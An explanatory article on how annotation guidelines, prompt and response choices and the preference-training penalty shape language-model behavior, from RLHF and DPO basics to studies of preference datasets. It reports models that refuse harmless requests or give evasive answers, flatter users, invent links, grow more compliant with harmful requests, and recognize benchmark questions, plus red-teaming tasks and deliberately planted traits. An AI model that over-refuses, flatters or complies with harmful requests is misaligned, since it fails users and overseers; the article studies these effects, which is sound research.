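# How Data-Collection Choices Shape the Behavior of Language Models

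## How can a choice made while collecting data show up in a finished model?

ChatGPT and similar assistants begin as networks that only predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a given text. Developers then train the network again, on data gathered for the purpose, so that it answers questions, declines certain requests and keeps a recognizable manner. Some people write example answers. Other people, or other models, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Gathering this data involves many decisions, called collection choices, such as how to word the raters' instructions, whom to hire, how to phrase the question raters are asked, and which prompts and candidate answers to show.

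Assistants also pick up habits that their developers did not plan. Some sound overconfident, pad their answers, refuse harmless requests or favor one side of a political question. A data-collection choice may cause such a habit, but so may the training algorithm or the pretraining text. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the collected data is used in training.

### From text predictor to assistant

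*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had only its first round of training, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the second round of training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

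Developers call that second round post-training. Lambert divides it into three kinds of optimization. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the question-and-answer format and the basic ability to follow instructions. Preference fine-tuning mostly trains style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves skills that a program can check, such as solving math problems or writing code that passes tests. Human taste shapes the model mainly through the first two.

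Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer collects pairs of a prompt and a good response, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each response more probable after its prompt, token by token. Formally, it minimizes −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) calls this the behaviorist approach because the model learns to copy what people did without any account of what makes a response good. If the examples are long and full of bullet points, the model shifts toward the same style, whether or not anyone wanted it.

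Developers can also train on existing examples, including ones generated by other models. For *Rufus-Air*, a recent recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation. Several of those datasets contain responses generated by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. By choosing these sources, the team also gave its model any habits of the older models to imitate. A dataset's share of examples can also differ widely from its share of the training signal. Mathematics and coding-agent data made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens on which the model trained, because those responses are long. General chat, where tone is easiest to notice, made up 17.7% of the examples and 12.2% of the tokens.

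### Comparisons and the reward model

Many qualities are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but few can write a good one on demand. Preference training takes advantage of this. Its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT, but OpenAI had published the method some months earlier in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a model called InstructGPT. The researchers used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors and gave them written annotation guidelines. The contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which drew on about 13,000 prompts. For a further 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses each.

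A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair is a preference comparison: a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons two raters would have given opposite answers. Training therefore has to capture how often people prefer one response to another, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

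P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here r is a score called the reward. Raters split evenly between two responses with equal scores, and the larger the gap in scores, the more lopsided the vote. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because only the gap matters. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A, so the formula can also be used to turn votes into scores.

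A reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to find the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters in its training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters outside that group with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues take the small drop as evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But all the raters had passed the same screening test and used the same guidelines, so the result cannot rule out quirks they shared.

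The fitting procedure uses each rater's label but not the reason for it. Suppose raters pick longer answers because they are more complete. Longer answers then get higher scores, and part of the increase may be for length itself, so an answer padded with repetition scores higher too. A choice made while collecting data can therefore give the model a trait that nobody mentioned to the raters and that no rater consciously rewarded.

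### Training against the scores

The next step needs no human labels. In InstructGPT it used about 31,000 further prompts: the model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights so that high-scoring responses became more likely. Left alone, this process goes too far. The reward model is reliable only for text like the text on which raters passed judgment, and a model that strays beyond that text can find responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point:

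maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the model's own responses, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the same response, and it is zero when the models are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to get higher scores.

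This objective has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a simpler method. The ideal model takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the model: r(y) equals β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences matter, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

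−log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, giving most weight to the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. PPO and DPO are both forms of preference optimization and in theory aim at the same ideal, but PPO has the model write new responses throughout training and relies on the reward model to score them sensibly, while DPO learns only from the pairs already in the dataset. Ideally, the responses in those pairs come from the model that is about to be trained, but developers often reuse public datasets of another model's responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, which brings its starting point closer to the data.

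Preference training is now one stage among several. The Amazon recipe has eight stages, and Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a score for open-ended quality is the easiest kind to game, and a late stage gives the model less time to game it. The model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark still rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during that stage.

### Where each collection choice enters

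A preference dataset is the product of three separate processes, and Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write it as a product of three probabilities. With p for the prompt, A and B for the two responses and y for the label:

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(A, B | p) · Pr(y | A, B, p)

The prompt factor, Pr(p), covers what people ask. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The team capped each customer at 200 prompts. More than 96% of the data was in English. Of the reward model's prompts, 45.6% were requests for open-ended writing and 2.6% were questions about a supplied text. If the prompts had come from a customer-service desk, the raters would have judged responses to different requests, however carefully they had been trained.

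The response factor, Pr(A, B | p), describes which pairs of answers raters see for a given prompt. The developer chooses which model or models write the answers, how much randomness they use, and whether to ask for answers that differ in a particular way. These choices determine which preferences can be measured, because raters can only show a preference about features on which the two answers differ. If neither answer to a prompt ever contains a joke, raters can't show whether they like jokes.

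Most of what people usually call data collection belongs to the label factor, Pr(y | A, B, p). This includes the annotation guidelines, the rater pool, the question format, and any AI judge that replaces human raters and follows a list of written rules, called a principle set. These choices determine the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response wins.

In real projects, choices about prompts, responses and labels overlap a little. InstructGPT's guidelines told raters to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, so the instructions shaped the mix of prompts as well as the labels. Its contractors also wrote some of the prompts, and a different group would have written different ones. Supervised fine-tuning data has prompts and responses but no labels, so guidelines for the people who write demonstrations directly affect the text that the model imitates.

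The split helps researchers decide what to hold fixed in an experiment. A controlled ablation trains the same model several times with one collection choice changed. It can keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the guidelines, so that any difference between the resulting models comes through the labels. When a company releases a new model with new raters, new prompts and a new algorithm all at once, outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes.

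### A preference of 60 to 40, followed through

Lambert gives an example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practice a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful before giving similar advice. Suppose raters choose the warm reply 60% of the time across many such pairs, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. The odds for warmth are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap between warm and blunt is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

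Suppose also that after supervised fine-tuning the model writes warm replies half the time. The ideal solution multiplies its odds of writing a warm reply by exp(0.405/β). At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, and the model ends up warm 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model is warm about 98% of the time, even though the raters' preference for warmth is still mild. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker preference and for a different starting point.

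| Raters who prefer the style | Starting model's use of it | Ideal use at β = 1 | Ideal use at β = 0.5 | Ideal use at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

In the middle row, a change in the guidelines that moved raters from indifference to a 55% preference would take the ideal model from 50% to 88% at the smallest β, so users would easily notice a change that is hardly visible in the labels. The bottom row shows the effect of the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. Raters there have the same taste as in the top row, but supervised fine-tuning has left a model that is seldom warm, and it remains so at β = 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyze both effects in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which the minority taste all but vanishes,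 preference collapse. They also show that without any penalty, a majority of 51% is enough for the ideal model to give the majority's answer every time.

A single reward score trained on pooled labels doesn't show whether raters share a slight preference or are divided. The reward gap between a warmer response and a less warm one is the same whether each rater picks the warmer one 60% of the time or 60% of raters always pick it and 40% never do.

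Real training moves a model toward the 98% but stops short of it. The formula assumes a network that can represent any distribution over responses and an optimizer that reaches the maximum. In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, and developers may stop it early to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The reward gap is also an estimate, and in real comparisons, responses differ in length, accuracy and much else besides warmth.

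The pull appears in practice. Xiao and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on a public set of comparisons, varying the penalty strength β while keeping the reward model the same. The average response was 108 tokens long at β = 1 and 131 at β = 0.1. For a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, the averages were 89 and 110. Both models are old and small by current standards, and length was not the main subject of the study. Still, the comparisons were the same in every run, and lowering β made the responses about a fifth longer. The labels determine the direction in which a model moves, while β, the starting point and the length of training determine how far it moves. Researchers disagree about whether the labels or these training settings usually matter more.

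### The traits, and how researchers measure them

Four traits recur in this research: length, tone, refusal and opinion. Length is the easiest to measure, as a count of words or tokens. It also confounds the other three, because more polite, cautious or thorough answers tend to be longer. When Movva and colleagues estimate how much a feature helps a response win a comparison, they control for the difference in word count between the two responses.

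Measuring tone, which covers warmth, formality and how sure an answer sounds, requires reading the text. Researchers ask human raters, or increasingly a second language model, which of two responses shows more of the quality. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors score each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts, expressed an opinion or passed a moral judgment. Most of the items came up too rarely to show a reliable difference between models. Later studies of tone have tended to use prompts that provoke the trait being measured.

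Evaluators measure refusal as the share of prompts on a fixed list that a model declines. They need one list of harmful requests, which the developer usually wants the model to decline, and one of harmless requests, where declining is a false refusal. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first list, so neither rate means much without the other.

Measuring a model's opinions takes the most steps. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) start with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote about matters of value. They turn the prompts into questions and keep 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. One question is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". The model under study answers each question five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The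 model's expressed stance on a topic is the average of these estimates over all its answers, and the researchers repeat the measurement at intervals during training to see when the stance changes. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. An answer that sets out both sides fairly and one that declines to discuss the subject would presumably both count as neutral, so a rise in neutrality can be a rise in refusals.

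## What can be read off a preference dataset before training on it?

A developer who measures length, tone, refusal and opinion in a finished model discovers bad habits only after training. The comparisons exist before then, but there are too many to read through to see what raters reward. LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, has published two sets of votes with roughly 240,000 comparisons in total. Researchers have usually guessed a feature, such as length or politeness, and counted how often the winning response has more of it, which only finds features that somebody thought of. Movva and colleagues developed a method that needs no such guesses and applied it to seven public datasets.

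### From pairs of answers to a list of features

The researchers first use an OpenAI model to convert both responses in each comparison into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers each, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract one list from the other. The result describes how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers.

To make the differences readable, a sparse autoencoder is trained on them. This is a small neural network that learns a short list of features and reconstructs each difference from a few of them. Here it learns 32 features per dataset and uses about four for a typical pair, so each feature has to stand for something that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of it, negative if B does, and zero if the feature does not separate the two. An autoencoder with 128 features learned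 more distinct features in total, but a larger share were near-duplicates, and it predicted raters' choices no better.

Next, the researchers name each feature by showing GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature is strong and asking what separates the two responses. GPT-5 answers with a phrase such as "uses emojis". To test the phrase, the researchers give GPT-5-mini only that phrase and 300 new pairs, and it marks which response in each pair fits the phrase better. They drop the feature if these marks do not correlate significantly with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. None of the steps so far uses labels, so a developer can run them on candidate responses before paying raters. The results show, for instance, whether the pairs differ mainly in style, as those in PRISM do, or in content.

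Labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression that the researchers run for each feature:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the regression fits the numbers a, b and c. Because length has its own term, b measures how much the feature matters between answers of equal length. The team converts b into a difference in win rate, which is the chance that A wins when A shows more of the feature minus the chance that A wins when B does. They shuffle which response counts as A, so a difference of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

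A short list of features can't capture everything that influences a rater. To see how much it misses, Movva and colleagues trained reward models, which can use anything in the text, on the same comparisons. They scored both on AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the reward models averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672. On average, the features recovered 67% of a reward model's gain over chance.

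That share was 93% on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022. The feature list for HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what a reward model learns from that dataset. Part of the gap may arise because the method ignores the prompt. On HH-RLHF, embeddings that included interactions between prompt and response predicted choices somewhat better. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so the lists describe matters of taste and don't show how much raters care whether an answer is right.

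One check compared the features with raters' own reasons. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, some raters explained why they preferred a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the features active on that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% when the features were picked at random.

### What different raters reward

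In nearly every dataset, raters preferred direct answers that stay on topic, and they preferred headings and lists to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points.

Most other preferences depended on the dataset, and some conflicted. On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, at −31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly declined a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing had an effect of −14 points. By the same arithmetic as before, raters there picked the refusal about 57% of the time, so even this dataset favors refusals only modestly.

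The datasets also conflict on tone. Because each dataset has its own feature list, Movva and colleagues wrote a common list and had GPT-5-mini mark 10,000 random pairs from each dataset against it. A flippant joke in place of advice raised a response's chances of being preferred on LMArena and in a collection of Reddit comments, but lowered them in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped strongly on LMArena but hurt more than any other listed feature in PRISM. The Reddit data uses upvotes instead of hired raters. The winning comment in each pair has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, so a joke may win because it entertained people who never needed the advice.

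Developers often pool several such datasets and train on the mixture. A single reward score hides such disagreements, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences may cancel out or push the model in a direction neither group wanted.

A strong effect is also easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that raters had marked these responses down for bringing up sustainability where it had nothing to do with the request. Without the examples, the drop could be mistaken for indifference to the environment, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The labels don't include the raters' reasons, so a reward model trained on them may learn to score sustainability low everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about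 it.

### Looking for the rule behind the choice

A different approach is to have a language model guess the raters' rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the labels and looks for a set of principles that would have produced them, the reverse of what an AI judge usually does.

Their algorithm shows a language model one comparison at a time, along with the winner, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each remaining principle, the language model goes through every comparison and either picks the output the principle favors or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm counts how often these picks match the real labels, then discards principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10%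 of the comparisons. To check the final list, the researchers give it to an AI judge and measure how many labels the judge reproduces.

The hardest test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labeled comparisons, with every label reversed. Without the extracted principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. With them, it agreed 66% of the time on pairs the algorithm had not seen. In a larger run on all 648 pairs, agreement was 34% without the principles and 61% with them. The principles carry information about the data, but GPT-4o still disagreed with more than a third of the labels when using them.

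Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 comparisons. Where it applied, a principle favoring numbered lists matched the raters' choice in 73% of cases on AlpacaEval, 62% on Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena) and 72% on PRISM. A principle favoring neutrality over information matched 58% on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, so Arena voters tended to choose the opposite. Movva and colleagues likewise found that PRISM's raters reward a neutral tone, but that they mark down a refusal to take any position.

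The two methods find different features. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features that each method produced on each of five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. Their own method had 43 out of 50, and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad rules, such as favoring clear answers, and it missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, but they used the published code and default settings of Inverse Constitutional AI for most of the comparison.

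Neither method can show why a rater chose a response. Findeis and colleagues point out that several principle sets may fit the same labels equally well. Some of the sets they extracted from AlpacaEval favored verbose or redundant responses, which the raters presumably didn't intend. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain in *From Weights to Words* that two options usually differ in many ways at once, and the choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Small classes are a more plausible reason than alphabetical order, but the standard Bradley–Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

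Wojtowicz and colleagues' solution is to have the system put its inferences into words after each choice, so that the person can confirm, remove or edit them. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on movies, limiting the model to a few named dimensions improved its predictions of later choices, and people's edits could improve them further. The approach looks weaker so far for chatbot answers. The named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains studied, and neither experiment asked people to compare chatbot answers.

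Developers who use an AI judge can also store its reasons as it produces the labels. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu (2026) has a language model classify each prompt and response by a fixed set of attributes. Written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts picks the winner. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored record without rerunning the model. In a trial on 200 prompts, the model produced usable records for 192. Lyu notes that a reproducible label can still be incorrect. If the model wrongly classifies a dangerous request as harmless, recomputing the label from the record will give the same wrong answer.

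### Flipping a thousand labels

Whatever the raters' reasons were, a developer needs to know whether a model picks up the pattern. Movva and colleagues tested this on the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena's data. They took up to 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. Then they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, as a reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives its highest score to the right answer.

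Guessing would get 25% of the benchmark's safety questions right. The reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% right, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. With 1,000 of the votes flipped, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The method found these 1,000 comparisons, a small fraction of the data, without anyone searching for refusals by hand.

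Movva and colleagues did not train an assistant against either version of the scores, however, so their experiment did not measure how much more often an assistant would decline harmful requests. That would depend on the training settings and on whether the starting model ever writes refusals for the reward model to score. Even the improved reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

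### Predicting the change, then training the model

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went on to train the model. They worked with Dolci, the public post-training data behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, which includes 259,922 preference comparisons. Like Movva and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, but they trained it on a language model's internal activations instead of on embeddings from a separate model. Its features therefore approximate concepts the model already has, and the researchers reasoned that preference training mostly strengthens or weakens such concepts.

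They made two kinds of forecast. For broad changes, they grouped the comparisons by the concepts that appear in either response. Within each group, they compared how often a concept appeared in the chosen and rejected responses, then subtracted the average difference for the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may be longer and so contain more of every concept. They kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data. For narrow changes, they started from a type of prompt and compared the chosen and rejected responses to it.

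Then they ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and compared its responses before and after. The broad forecasts closely matched the actual changes, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation. The narrow ones had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference partly to many prompt types making up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behavior noticeably.

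The 0.9 probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder both made the forecast and measured the result. DPO also learns directly from the analyzed pairs, whereas PPO learns from them through a reward model, which could make the forecast less accurate.

Some forecasts were specific enough to check by other means. The researchers found groups of comparisons in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and predicted that training would weaken the model's safeguards. After DPO, the model did comply with more harmful requests on standard tests. The same happened in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training had made them more compliant in general. Training also increased four behaviors predicted in the narrow forecasts: flattering replies to speculative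 physics, invented links on sensitive subjects, questionable fan fiction, and recognizing which benchmark a question came from.

Preventing the changes proved harder than predicting them. The team tried removing the relevant examples, and also subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training signal. Subtraction fairly consistently made the models refuse harmful requests more often again. Of the four narrow behaviors, only the invention of links decreased by a statistically reliable amount. The fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered it out of the preference data, and they then found a much larger cluster of it in the supervised fine-tuning data. The model also scored high on tests of general flattery before DPO began, and the comparisons contained little that could have taught it. An audit of the preference data alone would have traced these behaviors to the wrong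 training stage or found no source for them.

### How much each kind of evidence can prove

Patterns in labels are the easiest evidence to collect. They show that raters' choices correlate with a feature, on these prompts and between these responses, after controlling for length. Other differences between the responses may still explain the pattern, as with sustainability in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause raters' choices, but that a model can learn a feature either way. A correlation is therefore a reasonable basis for suspecting that a trait will appear. Its size is a poor guide to how strong the trait will be because, depending on the penalty strength, training can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit.

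When researchers alter some labels and retrain a reward model, they can attribute any difference to the labels they changed. Movva and colleagues can therefore attribute the higher safety score to the 1,000 flips. But a reward model only grades text. A higher grade for refusals shows which way preference optimization would push an assistant, but not how far.

The most direct way to test whether data causes a behavior is to change only the data and retrain the assistant. Bhalla and colleagues did this by planting traits. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts to show a target trait, and for 5% of the preference prompts they generated new pairs in which only the chosen response showed it. Models trained on the altered data picked up the traits, which included cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of working goblins into explanations. The goblin model mentioned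 goblins in about half of its responses to a set of benchmark tasks. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, the altered data caused the habit.

Their safety result is weaker evidence of this kind. Comparing a model before and after DPO shows that training on Dolci made it more compliant, but showing that particular comparisons caused the change requires another run without them. Two runs on identical data can also come out differently, so with only one run per condition, a chance difference may look like an effect. Ablation results also apply narrowly, because researchers tend to use small models to save money and a planted trait is usually more pronounced than the slight, mixed preferences in real labels.

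Natural experiments involve the models that people use, trained at full scale and often on data that no outside researcher could afford to collect. If users notice a new behavior after an update, the effect is large enough to matter, whereas an effect found in a laboratory ablation may not be. Updates tend to bundle several changes, so the cause is easier to identify if the company withdraws one change and the behavior goes away. If the company restores the whole earlier model instead, outsiders learn only that something in the update was responsible.

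## Does the wording of instructions to human raters change the trained model?

Annotation guidelines are easy to edit, but new wording has no effect until raters use it to label new data. Developers have blamed guidelines for several unwanted behaviors in their models. The best-known cases date from 2022 to 2024, when companies still paid contractors to label most of their safety data. For the wording to be the cause, it must have changed the labels, and those labels must have changed the model. Most of the accounts document one of these steps and assume the other.

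### Why an evasive answer could not lose

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic trained in early 2022 on two sets of comparisons. For one set, raters asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, an exercise called red-teaming. The red-teaming instructions, titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", gave the rater's goal as "to make the AI behave badly". At each turn raters picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. In training, the other reply counted as the better one. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "harmful" meant.

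Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The task design may explain why. Suppose a user asks for help with a bank robbery, and the model can write a plan, say only "I can't answer that", or refuse while explaining what is wrong with the idea and trying to talk the user out of it. Raters would judge the plan more harmful than either refusal. But when they compare the two refusals, they have to choose the more harmful one, and a reply that says almost nothing gives them little to object to. The team also discarded comparisons in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference, which presumably removed many pairs of equally harmless refusals. The labels therefore did little to train the model to explain its refusals.

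Continuing from the more harmful reply also meant that conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained few examples of a skillful answer to a harmful request. The team chose this design so that raters could fully explore the model's weaknesses. In early versions, raters instead had to choose the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful ones, which confused some of them and led to errors.

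Bai and colleagues attribute the problem only partly to the instructions. Declining to answer only requires the model to recognize a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Training therefore pushed harmlessness scores to the upper edge of what the comparisons covered while helpfulness still had room to improve. The penalty strength β was 0.001, so small that the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With such a weak penalty, even the mild preference for refusals that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, the public version of this data, can lead to frequent refusals. The researchers partly fixed the problem without changing any labels, by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

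The instructions for the helpfulness task may also have contributed. They said that for important or sensitive questions, the assistant should "encourage you to seek expert advice". One sample answer, on introducing a new dog to a cat, suggested a veterinarian, breeder or animal trainer if serious problems arose, which the instructions called appropriately humble. A model that learned from raters who followed these instructions might recommend professional help too often even without red-teaming. The researchers also trained models on the helpfulness comparisons alone, so counting how often those models recommend professional help would help separate the two explanations.

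### A new instruction for the test

Later the same year, Anthropic trained an assistant that almost never gave evasive answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes the earlier evasiveness to raters who had rewarded it. The researchers gave raters a new instruction to choose the more "nuanced, transparent and thoughtful" reply over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. This instruction does not explain the assistant's improvement, because it was not used to collect the training data.

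Raters used the new instruction only in the comparison tests that produced the paper's scores. The models trained on human harmlessness labels still learned from the old comparisons and were still often evasive. The assistant that engaged with difficult requests learned harmlessness from a language model that judged replies by written principles, so its improvement doesn't show whether the wording of instructions to people affects the trained model.

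The instruction seems to have changed how the models scored. Anthropic measures harmlessness with Elo scores, which it computes from head-to-head wins as in chess. In the earlier paper, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scored much higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. In the later paper, the gap was much smaller, and Bai and colleagues suspect this is because raters now marked down evasive replies. But the later tests also used workers from the contractor Surge AI instead of the platforms Upwork and MTurk, Anthropic had improved its pretrained models, and reinforcement learning began from a different starting point.

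A comparison within the later paper avoids most of these problems. As the helpful-and-harmless model continued to train, two ways of asking about harm gave opposite results. The model's harmlessness Elo declined, but it became steadily less harmful on a measure in which a language model predicted how a red-teamer would rate their own success at drawing out harmful content, from 0 to 4. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalized. A red-teamer would presumably rate an evasive reply as a failure, so the 0-to-4 measure would count it as safe. That measure is rough, since it used 64 selected prompts and the researchers caution that workers may apply the scale differently.

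The paper, which Anthropic published eight months after the original paper, also describes the earlier instruction inconsistently. The main text says that Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, while a footnote says that evasiveness may have come from asking them to choose the more harmful one. The original paper and its published instructions support the footnote.

### Priorities and gaps in OpenAI's guidelines

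InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation priorities reflected what they really cared about, but that using them in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. The evaluation guidelines still allowed raters to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

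The trained model's behavior was consistent with the training priorities. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, the model it was built from. But supervised fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions could also have this effect. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to train a second model on labels collected under the evaluation priorities.

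Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. They suspected this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the instruction.

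OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also says that underspecified instructions to labelers can lead to unwanted behavior. It describes a model that sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and at other times refused innocuous requests or hedged too much. The report offers underspecified instructions as a diagnosis but does not compare models trained before and after a correction.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when raters at OpenAI compared replies to requests about self-harm, some preferred replies that referred the user to a suicide hotline in the United States. That number would not help someone in another country. Without detailed guidance, these raters apparently relied on what they knew. The example is good evidence that vague instructions affect labels, but it doesn't show how often a finished model gave the wrong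 number. By the time such a mistake is found, a company may have paid for thousands of comparisons, and correcting it usually means relabeling the old ones or collecting more.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

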